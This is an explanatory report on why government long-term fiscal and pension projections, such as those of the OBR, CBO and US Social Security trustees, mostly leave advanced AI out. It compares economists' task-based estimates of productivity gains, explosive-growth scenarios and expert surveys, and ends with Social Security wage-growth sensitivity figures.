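# How governments treat advanced AI in long-term projections, and why they mostly leave it out

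## How governments project decades ahead, and where advanced AI would enter

Long-term projections show how a country's population, economy, pensions and public finances would develop under stated assumptions, usually over the next 30 to 75 years. Governments use them to judge whether current taxes can pay for future pensions, and how much a decision made now will add to the public debt decades later. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or more, could change almost every quantity in these projections. Researchers call the first such systems human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

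Most official projections nonetheless give AI a small addition to productivity growth, or leave it out entirely. Nick Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, an essay published in *Futures* in 2003, wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". The British projection runs well past that date, to 2076, and the American pension projection runs to 2100. Governments still make this assumption, mostly without stating it. Why do they, and are their reasons good?

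### Who makes the projections

Pension actuaries, budget offices and statistical agencies make most of governments' long-term projections, and they draw on one another's work. In the United States, a board of trustees reports to Congress every year on Social Security, the public scheme that pays retired workers, disabled workers and survivors. *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, sets out the economic assumptions behind that report. The scheme is funded mainly by a tax on wages, so the trustees measure its deficit against taxable payroll, the wages on which people pay that tax. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) defines the annual balance as income minus cost, each as a percentage of taxable payroll. A "pension deficit" is a negative annual balance.

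The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress and projects the whole federal budget ten years ahead. Congress uses these projections as a benchmark for deciding whether a bill triggers its budget enforcement rules. For its long-term outlook, CBO extends most of the same concepts by another twenty years.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a legal duty to examine whether the public finances are sustainable. Its latest 50-year projection, in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), uses population figures from the Office for National Statistics.

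### From births to budgets

Statisticians start with the population at each age, apply assumed birth and death rates, add net migration, and repeat this for every future year. This gives them the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people above retirement age divided by the number of working age. The OBR then models who takes part in the labour market at each age, and assumes that the unemployment rate and average hours stay steady. It multiplies the number of workers by average hours and by labour productivity (output per hour worked) to get gross domestic product, or GDP. The American trustees use the same formula.

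Productivity is the hardest term to pin down. The OBR derives it from a textbook growth model:

Y = A × K^α × G^β × L^(1−α−β)

Y is potential output, K private capital, G government capital and L hours worked. The exponents weight labour at two-thirds, government capital at a tenth and private capital at the remainder. A is total factor productivity (TFP), and its growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Technology enters the model through A. The OBR sets the growth of A by assumption, and nothing else in the model changes it. Because investment rises with output, each percentage point of TFP growth yields about one and a half points of labour productivity growth in the long run (one divided by labour's weight of two-thirds).

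The last step turns GDP and the age structure into a budget. The OBR estimates what an average person pays in tax and costs in services at each age. By its estimates, people cost the state more than they pay until about 21, pay more than they cost until about 67, and then cost more again. The OBR grows these amounts with the economy and multiplies them by the number of people at each age to project revenue and spending. The difference, plus interest, accumulates as debt.

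Official forecasters who include AI generally put it into A, as they would any general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions). But it may belong in L. Bostrom pointed out that machines with general intelligence might count as labour, and that copying one would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware. If so, L would no longer depend on births.

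### Baselines, unchanged policy and alternative scenarios

The central projection is the baseline, which usually assumes that current policy continues. CBO (2023) describes its long-term version as what would happen if current laws generally remained unchanged. Over fifty years, it becomes less clear what "unchanged" means. British law by default raises most tax thresholds and working-age benefits only with prices. If the OBR applied that rule literally until 2075, about two-thirds of the income distribution would be above the threshold for the 40 per cent tax rate, and benefits would lose more than half their value relative to earnings. The OBR does not consider that unchanged policy, so its baseline raises both with average earnings. The gap between the two interpretations widens faster the more wage growth exceeds price growth, so a large jump in productivity would make it harder to define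 unchanged policy.

For the later decades, forecasters hold each variable at a constant rate, called the ultimate assumption. The Social Security Administration assumes that American productivity will grow by 1.63 per cent a year from 2032 onwards, so a single rate represents nearly seventy years of technological change.

These projections are meant to show how large the fiscal problem becomes if nobody acts, not to forecast what will happen. In the OBR's baseline, public debt climbs from about 95 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300 per cent in 2075-76, but the OBR considers it "almost certain" that some government would step in before then. CBO likewise says in *The 2018 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2018) that its baseline figures are "not predictions".

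The warning applies better to policy than to the economy. The trustees call their central economic assumptions their expectation and their best estimates, and the 1.63 per cent productivity growth they assume is not set by law. Because the result is a projection, a forecaster can fairly leave out a tax rise that no legislature has passed. That is a much weaker reason to leave out a technology, so a forecaster who does so needs a further argument.

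Forecasters deal with uncertainty mainly through alternative scenarios, which are second projections with one or more assumptions changed, usually without a probability attached. CBO, which lists such work on its *Long-Term Economic Analysis* page, has published a set of eight, six varying the economy and two the budget. The trustees publish low-cost and high-cost versions of their projection. The actuaries also estimate probabilities by running 5,000 simulations in which births, wages, interest rates and other variables fluctuate much as they did in the past. The Social Security Administration says this method "reflects only what occurred in the historical period" and warns that the true range may be wider. The simulations therefore exclude changes without precedent. Governments also do foresight work, which describes several possible futures without choosing one as the basis for budgets,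 but its results are rarely included in the baseline.

### Faster growth and the pension formula

Small differences in annual growth make a large difference over decades. An economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year, roughly the OBR's baseline, is 2.1 times as large after fifty years. At 3 per cent it is 4.4 times as large, and at 10 per cent it is 117 times as large. Economists often reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates of 30 per cent a year or more.

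A country 117 times richer could still have a pension problem if pensions rose as fast as the wages that pay for them. How much of the growth reaches the pension fund depends on indexation, the rule for raising pensions.

In an invented scheme, the pension today equals 30 per cent of the average wage, and in fifty years there will be two workers for each pensioner. All growth comes from productivity, and wages keep pace with it. The scheme's cost as a share of payroll is the pension as a percentage of the average wage, divided by the number of workers per pensioner. If pensions follow wages, the cost in fifty years is 30 divided by 2, or 15 per cent of payroll, whatever the growth rate. If pensions follow prices, they keep their present purchasing power while real wages rise, so this share falls in proportion. Many schemes are mixed, with a worker's first pension depending on wages and later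 increases following prices. For mixed schemes, the table treats every pensioner as ten years into retirement.

| Growth a year | Output after 50 years (today = 1) | Cost, pensions follow wages (% of payroll) | Cost, mixed rule (% of payroll) | Cost, pensions follow prices (% of payroll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.1 | 15 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 3% | 4.4 | 15 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 117 | 15 | 5.8 | 0.1 |

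American Social Security uses the mixed rule. The Social Security Administration explains that higher wages raise taxable payroll at once but raise benefits only gradually, as new pensioners join. Each extra tenth of a percentage point of real wage growth improves the 75-year balance by about 0.19 per cent of taxable payroll. The gain comes from pensions lagging behind wages, and it is limited because that gap stops widening once every pensioner has retired under the faster growth rate.

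The British state pension gains less from fast growth because, over time, it rises at least as fast as wages. Under the "triple lock" it goes up each year by the highest of average earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5 per cent. The OBR puts its cost in 2075-76 at about 9 per cent of GDP under the triple lock, 7 per cent with a link to earnings, and 3 per cent with a link to prices. If growth stayed fast, earnings growth would nearly always be the highest of the three, so the triple lock would work like a plain earnings link.

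The same logic applies to the rest of the budget. In the OBR's higher-productivity scenario, debt ends up far below the baseline, mostly because the OBR assumes that governments let much of their spending grow more slowly than the economy. When it instead lets total non-interest spending keep its share of GDP, most of the improvement disappears.

### Jobs, wages, interest, health and lifespan

All of that assumes that wages keep up with output and people keep their jobs. If AI displaced workers faster than new jobs appeared, contributions would fall at once while existing pensioners kept drawing benefits, so the deficit would widen. The pension system would recover part of the loss decades later, because people with shorter careers earn smaller pensions. It is less clear whether AI would reduce employment at all, since it may mostly make workers more productive or create enough new work to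 replace what it takes over.

Output can also rise while the labour share falls. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and both the OBR and the trustees assume it stays roughly constant in the long run. In an OBR illustration, AI halves the share of GDP paid in wages and salaries, from 40 to 20 per cent, by 2075-76. Tax revenue falls by nearly 4 per cent of GDP, because the average tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. A scheme that taxes only payroll would fare worse, because with the labour share halved, GDP would have to double to bring payroll back to where it would have been.

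The OBR leaves total GDP unchanged in this illustration, which seems pessimistic, because a technology able to halve the labour share would presumably raise output too. Who bears the loss depends on how the labour share falls. If pay per worker drops, pensions linked to wages drop with it, and pensioners bear part of the loss. If jobs disappear but pay holds up, the pension fund bears the loss.

How fast a government's debt grows relative to GDP depends partly on the interest rate minus the growth rate (r − g). Each year the ratio of debt to GDP rises by roughly r − g times the existing ratio, plus any deficit before interest. If debt equals one year's GDP and r is half a percentage point above g, the ratio rises by about half a point a year even with no deficit before interest. Faster growth would help the government if interest rates stayed the same, as the OBR assumes in its productivity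 scenarios, but rates may well rise too. In CBO's *Economic Outlook Slides* (2026), rates remain above their average of the past decade partly because productivity rises faster. Higher rates hurt an indebted treasury but help a pension fund with reserves to invest, so the net effect is uncertain.

Health costs do not enter a pension deficit directly, but they draw on the same taxes. The OBR attributes part of their projected rise to the Baumol effect, in which hospitals have to match wages elsewhere although their own productivity grows more slowly. AI would slow the rise if it made hospitals more efficient, but speed it up if it raised productivity everywhere except in hospitals. New treatments could also add costs. Without these and similar pressures, the OBR's figure for health spending in 2075-76 drops from 13 to 9 per cent of GDP.

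The direction of the effect is clearest for lifespan, because longer lives widen the deficit under unchanged policy. On the OBR's figures, the average person has paid in about as much as they have taken out by age 82, and every year after that is a net cost. The Social Security Administration notes that death rates below age 50 are already so low that cutting them further adds few workers; the extra years fall mostly in retirement. A higher pension age would offset some of the cost, as would better health if it kept people at work for much longer.

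Advanced AI would probably move several of these quantities together. If it transformed both industry and medicine, it would bring fast growth and long lives at once, a combination missing from both the low-cost and high-cost scenarios. For the low-cost scenario, the trustees choose assumptions that help the scheme, pairing fast real wage growth (1.74 per cent a year after 2035) with a slow decline in death rates (0.27 per cent a year). The high-cost scenario pairs slower wage growth (0.53 per cent) with a faster decline in death rates (1.24 per cent).

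## The economic estimates behind official AI figures, and models that give far larger ones

Budget offices that estimate AI's economic effect usually draw on a handful of papers that estimate how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP) over the next ten years. Most of these papers use the same formula, yet their results differ by a factor of ten. Other models assume that AI could do nearly all work, including research, and some produce growth of 15 per cent a year or more.

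### Acemoglu's calculation

The formula comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by roughly that part's share of GDP times the percentage saving. If an activity that makes up 10 per cent of GDP becomes 5 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent.

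So Acemoglu needs the share of GDP in tasks that AI will affect within ten years, and the average saving in those tasks. He gets each by multiplying two other estimates. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists these estimates beside those of other economists.

About 20 per cent of GDP comes from tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning that a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Firms will not find it worthwhile to use AI for all of them. Acemoglu takes the profitable share to be 23 per cent, a figure from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of installing AI with the wages it would save. Multiplying the two gives the share of GDP affected:

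0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

For the saving, he averages two experiments, one with people doing professional writing and one with customer service staff, and gets a 27 per cent reduction in labour costs. Labour accounts for only about 53.5 per cent of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is smaller:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so TFP is 0.66 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

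Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI, with clear instructions and little need for context. His current estimate is about 0.55 per cent over the decade, according to an interview published in June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The calculation assumes very little progress in AI. It uses the savings that workers got from early chatbots, and the 23 per cent reflects what AI cost when the computer vision study came out.

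### Why others get more from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the formula and get a TFP gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's result with only one input changed to their value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
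| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Exposure matters most, since it alone triples the result and accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from ratings of individual tasks, whereas the 60 per cent comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, a method that counts far more work as exposed. The higher figure is therefore not a prediction that AI will get better. The study measured a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Much of the best-known disagreement about AI and productivity is about how to define exposure.

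The profitable share does depend on progress. Aghion and Bunel point out that a constant 23 per cent implies no fall in the cost of AI for a decade. In the computer vision study's own projections, the share reaches about 50 per cent after ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halve every year. The larger saving in labour costs comes from including a third experiment, in which programmers became 56 per cent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input.

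Even if every task in the economy were exposed to AI and profitable to automate, the formula with Acemoglu's other two inputs would give a TFP gain of only 14.4 per cent over ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. The gain is limited because AI is assumed to save only 27 per cent of labour costs on each task. Economists cannot simply raise that saving towards 100 per cent, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and a change of that size would also alter investment, wages and the tasks themselves. The formula suits AI that makes existing workers somewhat faster, but economists need a different model for AI that replaces them.

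Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computing boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI matches these, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Growth fell back after both episodes, and they expect the same once every firm has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Their figures leave out that possibility. How long the boost lasts makes a big difference to a 75-year pension projection. An extra 0.68 points a year for one decade would leave productivity about 7 per cent higher permanently, while the same addition for all 75 years would leave it two-thirds higher.

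### The OECD's estimates

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has produced the estimates that cover the most countries. Its *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. As in the OBR's growth model, the labour productivity figure is about one and a half times the TFP figure, so the two are not directly comparable.

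*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three quantities for each sector: the productivity gain from using AI on a task, the share of tasks exposed to AI, and the share of firms that use AI in their core business by 2034. The gain per task is 30 per cent, taken from the three most precise experiments. Between 50 and 80 per cent of tasks are exposed in finance, software and professional services, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. The paper bases its three adoption scenarios on earlier technologies. AI spreads as slowly as electricity did in the first, at the pace of computers and the internet in the second, and as fast as mobile phones in the third. These scenarios put adoption in the United States and Britain at between 30 and about 60 per cent of firms.

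Labour productivity growth rises by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in those two countries, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller knowledge-intensive sectors and slower adoption. Even the fastest scenario cautiously assumes that language models get no better than those of 2023 over the following ten years. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI is adopted, and some include extra software built on top of the models.

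Few of these estimates look beyond ten years. One that does, also using Acemoglu's framework, is *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and by 3.7 per cent by 2075, and will permanently add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth.

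### Have the modest estimates changed in 2026?

The modest estimates have changed little. Acemoglu has kept his, and OECD economists have slightly raised their range for the United States, to between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*). The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) includes the gains from cheaper imports made with AI. In its central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, depending on the country.

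The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports larger figures from the AI company Anthropic, which applied the same task-based framework to records of how people use its Claude models and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People who choose to use Claude for a task probably expect it to help, so these records may overstate the savings in other cases.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) drops the assumption that AI will not improve. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8 per cent reduction in the time a task took. Ten such years would cut task time by 57 per cent. Replacing the 27 per cent in Acemoglu's formula with 57 per cent only doubles his result, to about 1.4 per cent over the decade. In this framework, better AI has a large effect only if it also takes on more kinds of work.

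Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, let all of these inputs vary at once and cover the years to 2030. The MIT Stone Center has matched their inputs to Acemoglu's formula:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which AI is used | 20% | 40% | 60% |
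| Productivity gain per case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain a year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

The model's modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and its substantial one falls within the OECD's range. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth then reaches 15 per cent a year, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios have no probabilities attached.

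Productivity statistics are not yet enough to show which of these estimates are right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve Board economists find that AI's effect on American productivity looks small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas saw signs of AI gains in the upward revision of the same national figures in March 2026. Both could be right about the present, but their findings may be little guide to the 2040s.

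### When AI can do nearly all work

Acemoglu agrees that far larger gains are possible in principle, but he doubts that the AI they would require is close. He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI".

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model that case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can perform ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the work people can do. If there is none, and enough very complex tasks always remain, people keep finding work that machines cannot do and wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within twenty years and within five. Wages may start to fall well before full automation if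 machines take over tasks faster than investment adds the capital needed to keep the remaining workers productive.

Growth accelerates in such models mainly because capital can replace labour. In the OBR's growth model, labour has a weight of two-thirds, so doubling private capital with the same number of workers raises output by only about 18 per cent. Each further investment yields less, because there are too few people to use the new equipment. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears, and output can grow in proportion to capital:

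Y = B × K, so growth = s × B − d

B is what a unit of capital produces in a year, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose s is 25 per cent and d is 10 per cent. If a machine produces half its own cost in a year (B = 0.5), the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year. If it produces one and a half times its cost (B = 1.5), the economy grows by 27.5 per cent. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if machines are also cheap relative to what they produce.

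The other mechanism is automated research. Inventions tend to get harder to find, and the number of human researchers grows slowly, but AI researchers could multiply as fast as computing capacity and use each advance to make themselves more effective. Economists describe the outcome with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the research force grows, and speeds up if r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Even then, GDP could respond much more slowly.

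If AI automated both production and research, more output would fund more research, which would raise output further. In some theoretical models, this feedback makes the growth rate itself keep rising. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and cites one synthesis, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

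### Bottlenecks

The main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do may limit an economy's output. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does some of them at no cost, and the workers it frees move to the rest. If AI takes over half the tasks, output can at most double. At 90 per cent it can rise at most tenfold, and at 99 per cent a hundredfold. People would spend a growing share of their money on the last few human tasks, which is the Baumol effect on a much larger scale.

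Research has bottlenecks too, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several. AI may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case human researchers would still limit progress. Experiments need computing power, which takes time to build, and training new models needs data. Economists disagree about how much these bottlenecks matter for growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones holds that such "weak links" prevent the acceleration one might expect from automation, while a model by Davidson and colleagues allows runaway growth despite them if automation advances fast enough.

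The speed of automation matters in the simple example. A tenfold rise in output means growth of about 8 per cent a year if it takes thirty years, and 26 per cent if it takes ten. In the OBR's baseline, output only doubles in fifty years. Bottlenecks are a good argument against growth without limit, but a much weaker one for an AI effect of a tenth of a percentage point a year. To expect so small an effect, one has to believe that AI will leave most tasks unchanged or that firms will be very slow to use it.

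Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give a broader case for caution, although they describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and expect rapid gains in capability to continue. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. But they think this requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy
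- people keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap, and do not shift to personal services or scarce physical goods
- somebody has the income to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be fast growth, since an economy growing at 4.7 per cent doubles in 15 years. They have also bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so their caution covers only the first part of a 75-year projection.

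### What economists and AI researchers expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked experts for their own growth forecasts. They invited 4,866 experts, and their final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They added 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average.

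The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents then gave their median forecast of annual American GDP growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true. "AI experts" in the table are the company and policy groups combined.

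| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and either moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance. Their median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s was 1.5 per cent a year overall and 2.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. The difference of one percentage point is many times Acemoglu's figure. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a 10 per cent chance of GDP growth above 7 per cent in the late 2040s and a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1 per cent.

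These answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario. By the late 2040s, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for more than fifteen years, but the economists' medians put GDP in 2050 only 25 per cent above their overall forecast. In the fixed-proportions example above, automating a fifth of all tasks would produce that gain. The economists also expect fewer people to work in the rapid scenario, which explains a small part of theGDP gain being so low. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These are real obstacles, but the earlier technologies all needed people to install and operate them, and AI at the rapid level could do much of that work itself.

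The survey by Karger and colleagues also suggests that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ about how capable AI will become. The published models differ on both AI's capabilities and its economic effects.

| Estimate | What AI can do | Period | Result |
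|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Speeds up a fifth of the economy's work, at current costs | Ten years | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Speeds up 60 per cent of it, as computing gets cheaper | Ten years | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | What 2023 language models could do, in some scenarios with added software | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year |
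| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Performs almost half of today's cognitive work | To 2030 | GDP growth reaches 15% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid scenario | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | 2045–49 | GDP growth of 3.5% a year |

In the first four rows, growth is faster where AI is more capable. The last row has the most capable AI but much slower growth than the row above it. The extreme scenario describes work that AI actually does, while the survey describes work that AI could do and leaves respondents to judge how much of it firms would hand over. A forecaster who expects human-level AI could therefore still defend a low growth figure, but would also have to defend decades of slow adoption.

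Even the economists' overall forecast, which allows for the chance of slow progress, is higher than the official ones. They forecast 2.5 per cent for the late 2040s, compared with 1.6 per cent from CBO and 1.3 per cent from the OECD in the two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues cite. There is almost nothing to compare beyond 2050, because the survey stops there, most of the task-based estimates cover ten years, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's figure for 2075 describes the spread of generative AI, not the arrival of machines that can do most jobs.

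## United States Social Security: a 75-year projection based on past productivity

Most estimates of AI's economic effect stop after ten years, but the trustees of US Social Security need a productivity growth rate for every year to 2100. They assume 1.63 per cent, which is close to the average of the past fifty years and unchanged from their 2019 report. Their actuaries discuss AI in the memorandum explaining this rate and treat it as support for keeping the rate the same.

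### Three sets of assumptions

The intermediate projection is the trustees' best estimate, and the low-cost and high-cost versions lie on either side of it. The Social Security Administration gives these values:

| | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth a year | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
| Real wage growth a year after 2035 | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Long-run unemployment rate | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
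| Labour's share of GDP from 2035 | 62.0% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| GDP growth a year after 2035 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 75-year actuarial balance (% of taxable payroll) | −0.64 | −4.42 | −9.42 |

The actuarial balance is the scheme's existing reserves plus its income over 75 years, minus its costs over that period and a final reserve of one year's spending. It is given as a share of taxable payroll, with later years discounted. With a balance of −4.42 per cent, Congress would have to raise the payroll tax immediately from 12.40 to 16.83 per cent to close the gap. The alternatives also use different assumptions about births, deaths and migration, which explain much of the spread in the last row.

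The trustees think outcomes are unlikely to be as good as the low-cost projection or as bad as the high-cost one. According to *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), a set of slides by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, the range between these two projections roughly matches the middle 95 per cent of the actuaries' simulations, which leave out unprecedented changes. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent GDP growth for the late 2040s, without assuming rapid progress in AI. Of the trustees' projections, only the low-cost one reaches 2.5 per cent, partly because the workforce grows faster in it.

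### How the actuaries arrive at 1.63 per cent

The actuaries divide the economy into sectors, assume a rate of productivity growth for each, and weight each rate by the sector's share of GDP. The table uses figures from the Social Security Administration.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Growth a year, 1974–2024 | Assumed future growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, except farming | 75% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 1.50 |
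| Farming | 1% | 3.83% | 2.00% | 0.02 |
| Households | 7% | 3.01% | 1.63% | 0.11 |
| Government | 17% with nonprofits | 0.16% | 0% | 0 |
| Nonprofit institutions | (see above) | 0.29% | 0% | 0 |
| Whole economy | 100% | 1.60% | 1.63% | 1.63 |

For business productivity, the actuaries start from the average annual growth of 1.88 per cent between 1969 and 2019, which covers six complete business cycles. They assume 2.00 per cent because the average over the longest period with good data, 1959 to 2024, was 2.03 per cent. Farm productivity grew much faster while large corporate farms replaced small ones, but the actuaries expect this shift to slow.

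The household sector consists almost entirely of the rent that statisticians imagine homeowners paying to themselves. Since nobody works to produce it, the actuaries assume that it grows in line with everything else. That makes the calculation circular, but easy to solve. If g is growth in the whole economy:

g = 2.00 × (0.75 + 0.01) + g × 0.07, so g = 1.52 ÷ 0.93 = 1.63

The zeros come from how statisticians measure output. For government and nonprofits, they mostly count the hours staff work, valued at 2017 pay rates, so output per hour in any one branch is constant by definition. If AI let a tax office handle twice as many cases with the same staff, its measured productivity would not change. AI could transform these sectors, which make up a sixth of the American economy, with almost no direct effect on the official figure.

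The formula also assumes that employment does not shift between sectors. The actuaries say that such shifts "will undoubtedly occur" but that their direction is hard to predict. AI might make one direction more likely, if machines took over office work and more people moved into teaching and care. If government and nonprofits grew from 17 to 30 per cent of GDP at the expense of business, the formula would give productivity growth of 1.35 per cent instead of 1.63. Productivity gains from AI in business could therefore show up only partly in the economy-wide figure.

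The range from 1.33 to 1.93 per cent is narrow by historical standards. Productivity grew by 2.78 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28 per cent from 1973 to 1995, 2.48 per cent from 1995 to 2005, and 1.36 per cent from 2005 to 2024. Only the last of these rates falls inside the range. Fast and slow periods largely cancel out over 65 years, so a narrow range makes sense if the future alternates similarly. But the range leaves room for a lasting AI effect of only 0.3 percentage points. The low end of the estimate by Filippucci and colleagues for the United States is 0.4 points, although their estimate covers only ten years.

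### What faster growth would do to the deficit

The trustees test different rates of real wage growth, not of productivity growth on its own. Real wages grow more slowly than productivity for three reasons. Consumer prices rise faster than the price of everything the economy produces (0.35 points a year), a growing share of workers' pay goes into health insurance and other benefits (0.09 points), and working hours fall slightly (0.05 points). Subtracting these from productivity growth of 1.63 per cent gives real wage growth of 1.14 per cent.

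The Social Security Administration's *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026) has the results, with everything else as in the intermediate projection:

| Real wage growth a year after 2035 | 25-year balance | 75-year balance | Annual balance in 2100 | Reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | −3.43 | −5.61 | −8.94 | 2034 |
| 1.14% | −2.69 | −4.42 | −6.57 | 2034 |
| 1.74% | −1.98 | −3.27 | −4.55 | 2035 |

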